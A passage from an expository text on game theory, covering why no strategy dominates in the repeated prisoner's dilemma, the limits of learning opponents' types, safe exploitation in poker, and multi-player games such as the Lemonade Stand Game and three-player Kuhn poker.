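Grim is unforgiving, but people do play it. Programmers have entered it in tournaments, and laboratory subjects who choose strategies for the repeated game mostly pick Always Defect, Tit for Tat or Grim. A customer who never goes back to a shop that cheated him behaves similarly. Grim's punishment is also easier to justify than Tit for Tat's, because once both players expect defection for ever, neither gains by cooperating. When a Tit for Tat player retaliates against another Tit for Tat player for a single slip, the two start alternating defections. This is worth about 26.3 to the retaliator, while overlooking the slip would be worth 30.

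The conclusion holds without Grim. The table shows the most a player could earn against each of the four familiar strategies after each opening move, when δ is 0.9 and the player plays optimally from round two onwards.

| Opponent | Cooperate in round one | Defect in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 9 | 10 |
| Always Cooperate | 48 | 50 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 29.3 |
| Grim | 30 | 14 |

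Tit for Tat and Always Defect also call for different opening moves, so these two opponents alone rule out a dominant strategy for any δ above two thirds. Grim makes a wrong opening move more damaging. Against the other three opponents, the wrong opening move loses at most 2 points, so a player who was sure of never meeting Grim could defect once, watch the reaction and lose very little.

The proof depends more on how payoffs are counted than on Grim. If the match runs forever and only the long-run average counts, cooperating once against Always Defect does not lower a player's payoff, so the second premise is false. Tit for Tat is then a best response to both Always Defect and Grim. There is still no dominant strategy, but the proof needs Always Cooperate and Grim instead. These two play identically until the player defects. A player who never defects averages 3 against Always Cooperate,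 when always defecting would average 5. A player who defects even once averages at most 1 against Grim, when always cooperating would average 3. Wang and Lin (2020), in *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD*, use this long-run average and also start from the point that no strategy is best against all others.

### When only some opponents can occur

Axelrod counted every possible opponent because players cannot commit to a strategy in advance, so each has to allow for anything the other might do. Sometimes a player can rule out some opponents. A strategy is dominant relative to a restricted set of opponents if it is a best response to each of them, and this condition is easier to meet when the set is smaller.

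Always Defect is dominant for any δ relative to the set of opponents whose moves never depend on what the player does, because each round against them is a separate prisoner's dilemma. The set includes Always Defect, Always Cooperate, players who toss a coin and players who follow a fixed timetable. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, proved that Always Defect is also the best response to some opponents who randomise and look back only one round. These opponents reward bad treatment: they are most likely to cooperate just after the player has exploited them and least likely just after they have exploited the player.

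If the only possible opponents are Tit for Tat and Grim, and δ is above two thirds, cooperating throughout is best against both. Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grim are then all dominant relative to the set, since they earn the same payoff. If Always Cooperate is added to the possible opponents, no strategy is dominant, because the best response to Always Cooperate is to defect from the start, and Grim punishes that by defecting forever.

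Whether one strategy dominates another can depend on which opponents are on the list. Against the four strategies in the table, Tit for Tat always does at least as well as Always Cooperate, and it does better against Always Defect. But if the list also includes an opponent that defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and keeps cooperating only if the player did not retaliate, Always Cooperate earns 27 against that opponent and Tit for Tat earns about 11.8.

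### Errors and known odds

Real players make mistakes, which can blur the differences between opponents but need not leave a single best strategy. Suppose each move comes out as its opposite 10% of the time and δ is 0.9. Against Grim, intending to cooperate until it starts to punish yields about 21.3, while opening with an intended defection yields at most about 16.8. Against Always Defect, it is still best to defect, so no single strategy is best against both.

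Very heavy noise restores a dominant strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that as the error rate approaches one half, Tit for Tat becomes indistinguishable from a player choosing at random, and the best reply is to defect every time. But with δ at 0.9, errors must affect nearly 48% of moves before Always Defect becomes dominant. Smaller amounts of noise mainly break ties between strategies. Two Tit for Tat players who sometimes slip average only 2.25 a round in a very long match, however rare the slips, while a player who keeps cooperating with Tit for Tat stays close to 3 if slips are rare.

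Knowing how common each type is helps much more. If the opponent is Grim with probability *p* and Always Defect otherwise, a player who cooperates until the opponent defects earns 9 + 21*p* on average, and one who always defects earns 10 + 4*p*. Cooperation is better when *p* is above one in seventeen, or about 6%. A player who is unsure of *p* can use an average estimate, because the expected payoffs depend only on that average. But the better strategy still depends on the mix, so someone who puts the chance of meeting Grim at 3% should always defect, while someone who puts it at 10% should cooperate until the opponent defects.

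The best strategy against a mix of opponents may also differ from the best strategy against any one of them. Wang and Lin's 2019 paper shows that a single opponent who randomises and remembers only the last round can always be met with a best response that involves no randomness. But a player who also remembers only the last round may do best by randomising when facing several such opponents in a tournament.

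### Why the strategies are not equally good

The choice of strategy can matter even when no strategy is dominant. Against some opponents, though, all strategies do equally well, and Wang and Lin give a recipe for constructing such opponents. One of them cooperates 90% of the time after mutual cooperation, 70% after the player has exploited it, 20% after it has exploited the player, and 10% after mutual defection. Over a long match, every strategy averages 2 points a round against it. Changing just one of these probabilities can break the tie. If the 70% falls to 50%, Always Cooperate still averages 2 and is a best response, while Always Defect averages 1.67. If the 70% instead rises to 90%, Always Defect averages 3.

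Dominance is also of little use for weeding out bad strategies in the repeated game. Suppose two strategies that don't randomise respond differently to some sequence of the opponent's moves. An opponent can play that sequence, then cooperate as long as the player follows the first strategy and defect forever after any departure from it. When δ is above one half, the first strategy earns more than the second against this opponent. The second earns more against an opponent that rewards following the second strategy in the same way. So no strategy can be ruled out without some assumption about which opponents are likely. Equilibrium doesn't single out one strategy either. When δ is 0.9, two Tit for Tat players are in equilibrium, and so are two players who always defect. Neither arrangement lasts indefinitely in a population where new strategies keep appearing.

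As the Always Defect example shows, a strategy that is never outscored need not be dominant. In their 2020 paper, Wang and Lin call a strategy invincible if no opponent can get a higher long-run average score than it does when the two play each other. A strategy that looks back one round is invincible if and only if it never cooperates after mutual defection, does not always cooperate after being exploited, and has probabilities of cooperating after being exploited and after exploiting that add up to at most 1. Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Grim are all invincible, as are half of all the strategies that never cooperate after mutual defection.

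Axelrod says in a note that if players cared only about their lead over the opponent, Always Defect would be the one dominant strategy whatever the value of δ. That is too strong under the definition used here, because Always Defect does not always build the largest lead. It does not do so against the opponent discussed earlier, which defects in round one and then cooperates forever with anyone who cooperated in that round. With δ at 0.9, a player who cooperates first and then always defects falls 5 points behind but gains an average of 45 points on the opponent in later rounds, for an average final lead of 40, while Always Defect finishes level.

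## Working out the opponent's type during play

A strategy must open the same way against Always Defect and Grim, but it can change course later. A player could work out the opponent's type from its moves, then play the best response for the rest of the match. If this took few rounds and lost little payoff, one strategy would do almost as well against each opponent as the best response to it, and the lack of a dominant strategy would hardly matter.

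How much a player loses by learning an opponent's type depends on what the player must do to learn it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grim make identical moves against someone who never defects. The player has to defect to tell them apart, and Grim responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game.

### What a test costs

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the opponent plays Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat or Grim. The player can find out which by defecting in round one and cooperating in round two. If the opponent cooperates in round two, it is playing Always Cooperate, and the player defects for the rest of the match. Tit for Tat and Grim both defect in round two, so the player cooperates again in round three to tell them apart. If the opponent cooperates in round three, it is playing Tit for Tat, and the player keeps cooperating. If it defects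 again, it is playing Grim, and the player defects from round four onwards.

The expected totals are 5 + 2.7 + 0.81 × 50 = 48.2 against Always Cooperate, 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3 against Tit for Tat, and 5 + 0 + 0 + 0.729 × 10 = 12.3 against Grim.

| | Always Cooperate | Tit for Tat | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Defect, cooperate, then adapt | 48.2 | 29.3 | 12.3 |
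| Defect throughout | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| Best response | 50 | 30 | 30 |

Compared with steady cooperation, the test gains 18.2 against Always Cooperate, loses 0.7 against Tit for Tat and loses 17.7 against Grim. It correctly identifies all three opponents by the end of round three, but by then it is too late to restore cooperation with Grim.

Whether to test therefore depends on the player's beliefs before the match. Let *a* be the probability of Always Cooperate and *g* the probability of Grim, with Tit for Tat making up the rest. The average gain from testing is

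18.2*a* − 0.7(1 − *a* − *g*) − 17.71*g*,

which is positive when *a* > 0.037 + 0.9*g*. If Grim is impossible, a 4% chance of meeting Always Cooperate is enough to justify the test. If the chance of Grim is 10%, the chance of Always Cooperate must be about 13%, and if it is 30%, about 31%.

When the three opponents are equally likely, the player loses an average of 0.07 a match by testing. A better test, in which the player defects in rounds one, two and four and cooperates in round three before adapting, gains an average of 0.15. Both tests are large gambles with average results close to zero.

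Waiting doesn't help, because the player gets no evidence of the opponent's type while cooperating. Each round of delay reduces the gain from a worthwhile test by a tenth. Longer matches don't remove the risk either. With δ at 0.99, the condition becomes roughly *a* > 0.005 + 0.99*g*, so the player should test if Always Cooperate is slightly more likely than Grim.

### Three standards weaker than dominance

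The calculation above looks for a Bayesian best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff given the player's beliefs. With *p*(*t*) now the player's probability for type *t*, it maximises

Σ *p*(*t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*), added up over all types *t*.

Here *s* is a plan for the whole match, so the sum includes the value of anything the player learns during it. A player who maximised only the next round's payoff would always defect and never consider a test.

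During the match, the player revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule. After a history of moves *h*, the probability of type *t* becomes

*p*(*t* | *h*) = *p*(*t*) × Pr(*h* | *t*) / Σ *p*(*t*′) × Pr(*h* | *t*′),

where Pr(*h* | *t*) is the chance that type *t* would have made the moves seen so far, given the player's own moves, and the sum runs over all types *t*′. If the opponent defects in round two of the test, Always Cooperate drops to probability zero, while Tit for Tat and Grim keep their odds relative to each other.

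A player who distrusts all such probabilities can look at the worst case instead. The maximin strategy has the highest guaranteed payoff:

max over *s* of min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*).

Against the three opponents in the table, cooperating throughout guarantees 30 points. But if the opponent could be anyone, the highest guaranteed score is 10 points, from Always Defect. Adding one hostile type to the list can therefore change the recommendation from cooperating to defecting, however unlikely that type is.

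Minimax regret judges a strategy by how far it falls short of the best response. The regret of *s* against *t* is

*r*(*s*, *t*) = max over *s*′ of *u*(*s*′, *t*) − *u*(*s*, *t*),

and the player picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Steady cooperation has a regret of 20 against Always Cooperate, the test has a regret of 17.7 against Grim, and defecting throughout has a regret of 16 against both Grim and Tit for Tat. A player can do better by randomising at the start, cooperating throughout with probability 4/9 and defecting throughout otherwise. The regret is then 8.9 against each of the three opponents. No strategy can improve on this, because if the opponent is Always Cooperate with probability 4/9 and Grim with probability 5/9, every strategy has an average regret of at least 8.9.

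Maximin favours cooperation, minimax regret favours a lottery, and the Bayesian choice depends on how likely each type of opponent is. Bayesian best response makes the fullest use of what the player knows, but it can lead to poor payoffs if the player misjudges how common Grim is.

### Opponents who forgive a test

A strategy that learns its opponent's type during play can be best against every type if it can recover from the mistakes it makes while learning. Suppose the match runs for ever, only the long-run average counts, and the opponent is either Always Cooperate or Tit for Tat. A strategy can defect once as a test, then keep defecting if the opponent still cooperates and return to cooperation if it retaliates. This averages 5 points a round against Always Cooperate and 3 against Tit for Tat, the most any strategy can get against either, so it is dominant relative to that pair. It is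 no longer dominant if the opponent could also be Grim, which defects for ever after a single defection.

An example from Wang and Lin's 2019 paper shows how much a player can lose by having too little memory to learn. Their tournament has eleven players, each of whom remembers only the previous round. Nine of the player's ten opponents are a common type, and the best response to them is Always Cooperate. The tenth is a rare type that rewards bad treatment, and the best response to it is Always Defect. The player must use the same strategy against all ten. The table gives long-run averages per round.

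| | Common type | Rare type | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| Always Defect | 1.67 | 4.00 | 1.90 |
| Tit for Tat | 1.87 | 2.21 | 1.90 |
| Randomising strategy | 1.89 | 3.12 | 2.02 |

Tit for Tat is narrowly the best of the 15 deterministic strategies with one round of memory that Wang and Lin compared, but the randomising strategy does better. The randomising strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting the opponent. It cooperates 90% of the time after being exploited and 10% of the time after mutual defection. It is not a best response to either type, but it does fairly well against both. Wang and Lin found it by computer and did not prove that it is the best of its kind.

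A player with a longer memory could do better still. While the player defects, the rare type cooperates 60% of the time after a round of mutual defection, and the common type only 10%. Each such cooperation multiplies the odds of the rare type by six, so two of them shift the odds from nine to one in favour of the common type to four to one in favour of the rare type. Both types respond only to the last round, so a long test does not lower the long-run average payoff. A player who kept testing occasionally could approach 2.00 against the common type and 4.00 against the rare one, or 2.20 over the whole field.

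In matches of ordinary length, testing opponents takes time that the player could spend earning. In *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) rejected a long phase of random probing. They judged that its losses would almost certainly cancel the later gains unless the player faced the same opponent for an extremely large number of games. Their poker program instead starts with a Nash equilibrium strategy and updates its model of the opponents as it plays. After a set number of hands, it switches to a best response to that model.

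### Opponents that look alike

A player can predict an opponent's moves perfectly without knowing its type. Someone who cooperates with Grim for a hundred rounds will correctly predict cooperation in every round and still not know whether the opponent is Grim or Always Cooperate.

Even a player who tests may be unable to tell some types apart. An opponent might punish a defection for twenty rounds, then cooperate again if the player has cooperated throughout. For those twenty rounds, it behaves exactly like Grim. A player who keeps cooperating to find out gives up a point a round, and if the opponent is still defecting after twenty rounds, it might still forgive after thirty or fifty.

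No method of prediction works against every opponent. Nachbar (1996) gives a short proof in a working paper titled *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. A prediction rule turns the moves so far into a probability that the opponent will cooperate next. For any such rule, an opponent could cooperate whenever this probability is one half or less and defect whenever it is higher. The rule's forecast would then be wrong by at least one half in every round. A learning strategy must therefore start by ruling out some opponents, if only implicitly.

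### When both players are learning

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using, both will learn to predict the course of play. Economists call this condition a "grain of truth". If both players also play best responses to their beliefs, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

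A player can easily include the opponent's actual strategy among those it considers possible when the opponent is a fixed type on a known list. This is much harder when the opponent is also learning, because the opponent's strategy then depends on its own beliefs. The published version of Nachbar's paper (1997) shows that in many repeated games, each player ends up choosing "a strategy that his opponent was certain would not be played".

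In Nachbar's example, two players repeatedly play matching pennies. Each believes that the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a coin every round, and gives each possibility some weight. Each could learn to predict an opponent who used any of these three strategies. But the best response to these beliefs is to watch the opponent's first move and then keep playing the side that beats it, a strategy that is not one of the three.

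Suppose both players open with heads. From round two onwards, the player who wants a match always shows heads and the one who wants a mismatch always shows tails, so the player who wants a match loses every round. After seeing heads and then tails, the losing player concludes that the opponent must be tossing a coin, and no number of further tails will change that conclusion.

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), a more general version of the theorem states that three conditions cannot hold together:

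- **Learnability:** each player would learn to predict the course of play for any pair of strategies that the players consider possible.
- **Consistency:** each player has a best response, or something very close to one, among the strategies that the other considers possible.
- **Diversity:** the strategies considered possible include simple variations on one another, such as the same plan with heads and tails swapped.

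The proof relies on every deterministic strategy in matching pennies having what Nachbar calls an "evil twin", an opposing strategy that beats it in every round. Diversity means that the player must consider the twin possible. A player facing the twin would learn to predict it and then want to switch. So the original strategy is not a best response to the player's beliefs in every situation that might arise. Randomising does not avoid the problem, because a randomising strategy can be a best response only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are best responses too.

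The theorem assumes two players who see every move and discount future payoffs. It holds for sufficiently impatient players in any game where neither has a weakly dominant action in a single round. It holds for players of any patience in games such as matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games. It does not cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is dominant in a single round. The difficulty in that game comes from how Grim responds to a test, and it would remain even if the player had accurate beliefs about the possible types.

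Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can learn about each other if they consider only a narrow range of strategies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example in which every strategy cooperates until a set round, or until someone defects, and then defects for ever. A player who expects the opponent to stop cooperating in round fifty does best to stop in round forty-nine. This response is also one of the strategies the players consider, but only because both have ruled out Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate in advance.

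Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that perfectly rational players may be unable to learn to predict each other, whatever their beliefs and however they learn. In their example, two players repeat a game like matching pennies for prizes, and neither knows how much the other values each prize. If one player is sure to show heads, an opponent who predicts this will respond in a way that makes the first player want to show tails. For both to predict well, at least one must randomise. A perfectly rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. The players' values for the prizes could be any numbers in a range, so the chance of exact equality is zero. With probability one, therefore, at least one player never learns to predict the other.

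This proof depends heavily on perfect rationality, because a player who ignored tiny differences in payoff could randomise anyway. It also concerns only predictions of the next move, so an outsider who counted heads and tails over many rounds might still find them close to equilibrium proportions.

Norman (2022) narrows Nachbar's result in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, arguing that players only need to be able to predict opponents who play well in their own interest. In a coordination game, an evil twin that keeps its opponent from coordinating also hurts itself, so a rational player would not use it. Bayesian learning can then succeed in many coordination games. In matching pennies, the twin gains by beating its opponent, so the difficulty remains.

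Wyeth and colleagues avoid Nachbar's impossibility result in a different way. They construct a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer program could carry out, together with best responses to beliefs over the whole set. This set violates Nachbar's assumption that every randomising strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the set. Players with such beliefs eventually come close to equilibrium, and in matching pennies impatient players learn to randomise almost evenly. But the strategies rely on an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device themselves. A computer can approximate the device's answers, but there is no way to determine how close the approximation is at any point. The result therefore proves that consistent beliefs exist but does not provide a practical method of learning.

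### Exploiting a weakness safely

An opponent's apparent weakness may also be a misreading or a trap. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium strategy offers protection against both. It earns at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, against any opponent. The exploitability of a strategy σ measures how much of that protection a player gives up by using it instead:

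expl(σ) = (the most any opponent can win against σ) − (the opponent's value of the game).

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Suppose an opponent in rock, paper, scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium strategy of choosing evenly earns 0 on average. Always playing paper earns 0.25 a round but has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who switched to scissors would win every time. If the player thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the opponent will switch to scissors, choosing evenly is better. Mixing the two strategies reduces the gain and the exploitability in the same proportion, so playing paper 46% of the time and choosing evenly otherwise gives 46% of the gain and 46% of the exploitability.

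Poker allows a much better trade between exploiting an opponent and limiting one's own exploitability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, computed responses for Leduc hold'em, a miniature two-player form of poker, assuming that the opponent follows a model of its play with probability *p* at each decision and otherwise plays as well as it can. This is a form of restricted response. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that the original version amounts to choosing the best reply among strategies whose worst-case loss stays within a limit. With *p* at one half, against an opponent with many small weaknesses, the response captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability.

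Li and Huang's program starts from equilibrium and counts how often the opponent takes each action in twelve groups of situations. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when the evidence clearly shows that it differs from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest difference consistent with the evidence. Before playing a response, the program calculates the most that any opponent could win against it, and discards the response if that amount exceeds a preset limit. Because this check does not use the model of the opponent, a mistaken model can reduce the program's winnings but cannot make it play a response that exceeds the limit.

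In the comparisons, a program that immediately played a best response to its partial model lost 0.66 chips a hand against one opponent with many small weaknesses. A more cautious program, which waited for strong evidence, never tried to exploit any of the twelve opponents of this kind. A third used the same model as Li and Huang's program but mixed equilibrium play with a full best response, as in the rock, paper, scissors example. Its exploitability reached 2.04 chips a hand, above the budget of 0.15. Li and Huang's program stayed within budget and won 6.2 times as much above the equilibrium payoff as the cautious program. In a larger version of the game, short matches often ended before Li and Huang's program had enough evidence to exploit its opponent.

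A player can also limit the total risk over a match. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for symmetric zero-sum games that starts close to equilibrium and doubles the weight on a learning strategy each time the results suggest that equilibrium play is missing a chance to win more. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the equilibrium uses every action, as in rock, paper, scissors, the algorithm's total expected loss relative to equilibrium is at most 1, however long the match. Against a fixed opponent with an exploitable weakness, its winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

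Müller and colleagues measure regret differently from the minimax standard above. They compare the player's total with that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, taking the opponent's actual moves as given:

regret = (best fixed strategy's total against those moves) − (player's total).

Their algorithm keeps this regret growing at roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The measure works well against opponents who do not react, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it leaves out the payoffs a player loses by provoking a reaction. Someone who always defects against Grim has no regret in this sense, because defecting was the better reply to every move Grim actually made, even though cooperating would have earned more than twice as much.

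## Several different opponents at the same table

Equilibrium play protects a player in a two-player zero-sum game, but that protection disappears when a third player joins, even if the payoffs still add up to a constant. Two opponents can together hurt the third player, sometimes without intending to, and the best response to one opponent may depend on how the other plays.

When a player had to make one move against both Tit for Tat and Always Defect, the player's total payoff was the sum of the payoffs from the two pairings. Many games with three or more players cannot be split into pairs this way, so results from two-player matches may not predict what happens when everyone plays at once.

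### Three sellers on a ring

Martin Zinkevich proposed the Lemonade Stand Game for a tournament between computer programs. Three sellers work on a round island with twelve places for a stand, laid out like the hours on a clock. Each day for 100 days, they choose places at the same time, without communicating. Customers live all around the shore and buy from the nearest stand.

In *EA2*, Sykulski, Chapman and colleagues give a seller's payoff as the distance to the nearest rival clockwise plus the distance to the nearest rival anticlockwise. If two sellers choose the same place, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If all three choose the same place, they get 8 each. The payoffs always total 24, so an equal share is 8.

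The two rivals divide the ring into two arcs, and a seller who stands apart from both earns the length of the arc she is in. With rivals at 12 and 3 o'clock, the arcs measure 3 and 9, so she does best anywhere from 4 to 11 o'clock, where she earns 9. With rivals at 12 and 6 o'clock, both arcs measure 6, so she earns 6 wherever she stands, even if she joins a rival, and the two rivals share the other 18.

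If the seller stands at 6 o'clock and one rival stands at 12 o'clock, her payoff depends on where the second rival stands. She earns 12 if the second rival is also at 12 o'clock, 9 if it is at 3 o'clock, and 6 if it joins her at 6 o'clock. With no second rival, the same rule would give both sellers 12 every day, because the two distances always add up to the whole ring. Every two-player match would be a draw, so even a complete set of such results would not show how a strategy does among three players.

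Sykulski and colleagues use three opponent types. Stick picks a place and stays there. Follow moves each day to the place opposite where one rival was the day before, and chooses a Stick player to follow if there is one. Random picks a new place at random every day. The table gives a player's average daily payoff from each way of playing.

| Opponents | Play Stick | Play Follow | Play Random |
|---|---|---|---|
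| Stick and Follow | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Stick and Random | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Follow and Random | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Two Sticks | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Two Follows | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Two Randoms | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The best response to a Stick opponent depends on who else is playing. If the third player is Random, following is better, because the follower and the Stick player sit opposite each other and average 9. If the third player is Follow, sticking is better. Two followers would both sit opposite the Stick player and get 6 each, while a second Stick player has an even chance of being the one Follow sits opposite.

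### The first Lemonade Stand tournament

Nine teams each entered one program in January 2010. Every group of three programs played together several times, and EA², the entry from Sykulski and colleagues, had the highest average score.

| Program | Way of playing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| EA² | Sticks or follows, depending on the opponents | 8.62 |
| Pujara | Sticks, but moves if its payoff falls too low | 8.52 |
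| RL3 | Sticks or follows, with some extra tactics | 8.51 |
| Waugh | Mostly follows | 8.20 |
| ACT-R | Switches between sticking and following | 8.15 |
| Schapire | Mostly follows | 7.75 |
| Brown | Uses Bayesian and regret methods | 7.67 |
| FrozenPontiac | Mostly follows | 7.58 |
| Kuhlmann | Random | 6.99 |

EA² looks for an opponent to partner with. It stands still for the first five days, then scores each opponent on how little it moves from day to day and how close it comes to the place opposite a rival's last position. Recent days count for more. If one opponent resembles Stick and the other resembles neither type, EA² moves opposite the one that resembles Stick. If one resembles Follow, EA² stays put so that the opponent can move opposite it. If an opponent is following a rival who keeps moving, EA² goes to the rival's last position, so that the follower ends up opposite EA² too.

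When the two opponents have already paired up, EA² tries to separate them. It chooses the same place as the opponent more inclined to follow, which lowers that opponent's payoff, then moves to a place that would reward that opponent for changing partners.

This worked in almost every combination that Sykulski and colleagues examined in detail. The exception was a game against Pujara and RL3, in which EA² averaged 6.84, RL3 7.91 and Pujara 9.23. EA² tended to wait at the start, which helped it look reliable to other programs, but here the delay let RL3 reach the place opposite Pujara first. EA² then failed to break up the pair.

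Pujara's joint second place is perhaps the more surprising result, since its strategy was close to standing still. A predictable player loses every round of matching pennies, but in this tournament predictability attracted partners, because many of the other programs were looking for someone to sit opposite. Pujara would not have had this advantage against only Stick players.

### Why equilibrium loses its guarantee

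Equilibrium play is safe in a two-player zero-sum game because an opponent who cannot gain by changing strategy cannot hurt the player either. With three players, an opponent's change of strategy may gain that opponent nothing and still hurt the player, because the third player can gain what the player loses.

Sturtevant and Bowling (2006), in *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents*, illustrate this with a small game in which Player 1 moves first and can see every possible outcome. After one opening, Player 2 chooses between two outcomes that are both worth 4 to Player 2, but one gives Player 1 a payoff of 6 and the other gives 1. A second opening gives Player 1 a payoff of 3 if Player 2 plays well. The standard calculation breaks the tie arbitrarily, so it may value the first opening at 6, although Player 2 has no reason to prefer that outcome. In a two-player game where the payoffs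 always add up to the same total, outcomes that are tied for one player are also tied for the other.

A player may also follow a different equilibrium from the others. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a voting game in which three players each pick 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get ½ each and the one in the minority loses 1. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone picking 1. A player who follows the first while the others follow the second loses every round, even though each player's strategy is part of an equilibrium.

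Randomising helps only a little. A player who picks 0 with probability *p* averages −*p* if both opponents pick 1, and −(1 − *p*) if both pick 0. Tossing a fair coin therefore gives the best worst case, −½, which is still below an equal share of 0. The Lemonade Stand Game has a similar gap. Choosing places at random guarantees an average of 6, and no strategy can guarantee more, because the rivals may always sit opposite each other. The random entry in the 2010 tournament averaged about 1 more than this guarantee.

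The Lemonade Stand Game also has many equilibria. With one seller's place fixed, Sykulski and colleagues count 53 equilibria among the 144 ways to place the other two. If each seller picked an equilibrium at random and played her part in it, the three would end up in an equilibrium only 37% of the time.

Ge and colleagues asked when a player can be sure of an equal share in a symmetric game, where every seat has the same options and payoffs. They found that all the opponents must use the same strategy, and any changes to it must be slow enough for the player to learn it. If either condition fails, there are games in which no method guarantees an equal share. If both hold, the player can get an equal share by copying the opponents, because everyone is then using the same strategy.

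### Moving profit between opponents in three-player poker

Three-player Kuhn poker is a miniature poker game in which each player gets one card from a deck of four: ace, king, queen and jack. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2018) solves a very short version in which the first two players must check (stay in without betting). Player 3 can then check or bet one chip. If Player 3 bets, Player 1 calls or folds, and then Player 2 calls or folds. The highest card among those still in wins the pot.

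Suppose the pot starts with 5 chips. In one set of equilibria, the players do the following:

- Player 3 always bets with an ace, never bets with a king, and bluffs with a jack one time in three.
- Player 1 calls only with an ace.
- Player 2 calls with an ace, and also with a king if Player 1 has folded.

Player 3 still has to decide how often to bluff with a queen. The table shows how many chips such a bluff gains or loses, compared with checking, in each of the six possible deals.

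| Player 1 holds | Player 2 holds | Response to the bluff | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | King | Player 1 calls | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ace | Jack | Player 1 calls | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| King | Ace | Player 2 calls | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Jack | Ace | Player 2 calls | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Jack | King | Player 2 calls | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| King | Jack | Both fold | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Average | | | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

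Player 3 breaks even on these bluffs, while Player 1 loses half a chip each time and Player 2 gains half a chip. Player 1 loses by having to fold a king that would have won the pot, and Player 2 gains by calling bluffs that Player 1 has let through.

This freedom is limited because Player 1 will start calling with kings if Player 3 bluffs too much. Let *b* be the rate of bluffing with a jack plus the rate of bluffing with a queen. When Player 1 holds a king, calling loses 1 chip compared with folding in each of the two deals where Player 3 has an ace. If Player 3 is bluffing, calling loses 1 chip when Player 2 has the ace and gains 6 otherwise. Over the six possible deals, calling gains a total of 5*b* − 2 chips compared with folding, so Player 1 does at least as well by folding as long as *b* is at most 2/5. Player 3 already bluffs with a jack 1/3 of the time, so they can bluff with a queen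 at most 1/15 of the time.

Compared with a game without betting, Players 1 and 2 each lose 1/24 of a chip a hand if Player 3 never bluffs with a queen. If Player 3 bluffs with a queen as often as equilibrium allows, Player 1 loses 1/20 and Player 2 loses 1/30. Player 3 gains 1/12 in both cases. These are all equilibria, so Player 1 cannot do better by changing strategy alone. Player 1's result depends on how often Player 3 bluffs, even though that choice does not affect Player 3's own winnings.

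At the limit, Player 1 can retaliate by calling with every king, which costs Player 1 nothing and moves 1/60 of a chip per hand from Player 3 to Player 2. Billingham points out that when players rotate seats, two of them could form an alliance and pass profit to each other, and that the third player will sometimes sit in the seat with the power to favour one of them.

This kind of transfer is not available at every pot size. In the short game it exists at a pot of 5 and, in a different form, at pots above about 6.8. But it also appears in the standard game, in which each player puts in one chip at the start and anyone may bet. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a family of equilibria there in which the payoffs per hand are

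Player 1: −(½ + β)/24, Player 2: −½/24, Player 3: (1 + β)/24,

where Player 2 controls β and can set it anywhere from 0 to ¼ by changing how often to bet with weak cards. Player 2 loses about 0.021 chips a hand whatever β is. Raising β to its maximum increases Player 1's loss from 0.021 to 0.031, and Player 3 gets the difference.

Players who choose from different equilibria in the family can also hurt themselves. In an example from Szafron and colleagues, Player 2's loss rises to 0.031 when Players 2 and 3 use strategies from different equilibria. Player 2 can hold the loss at 0.021 by betting equally often with the two lowest cards, but only if the other players also choose strategies from the family.

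The details may depend partly on the small deck. Billingham (2018), in *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards*, describes the standard four-card game as qualitatively different from versions with more cards, where the equilibria form very complicated patterns. Choosing among equilibria also remains difficult when players adjust as they play. Billingham (2018), in *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker*, studied a game in which a jack can never bet or call, and found three coexisting equilibria at some pot sizes. When the model's players slowly changed their betting to earn more, they never settled at any equilibrium, though their average profits stayed close to those of one of the equilibria.

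### Strong play without a guarantee

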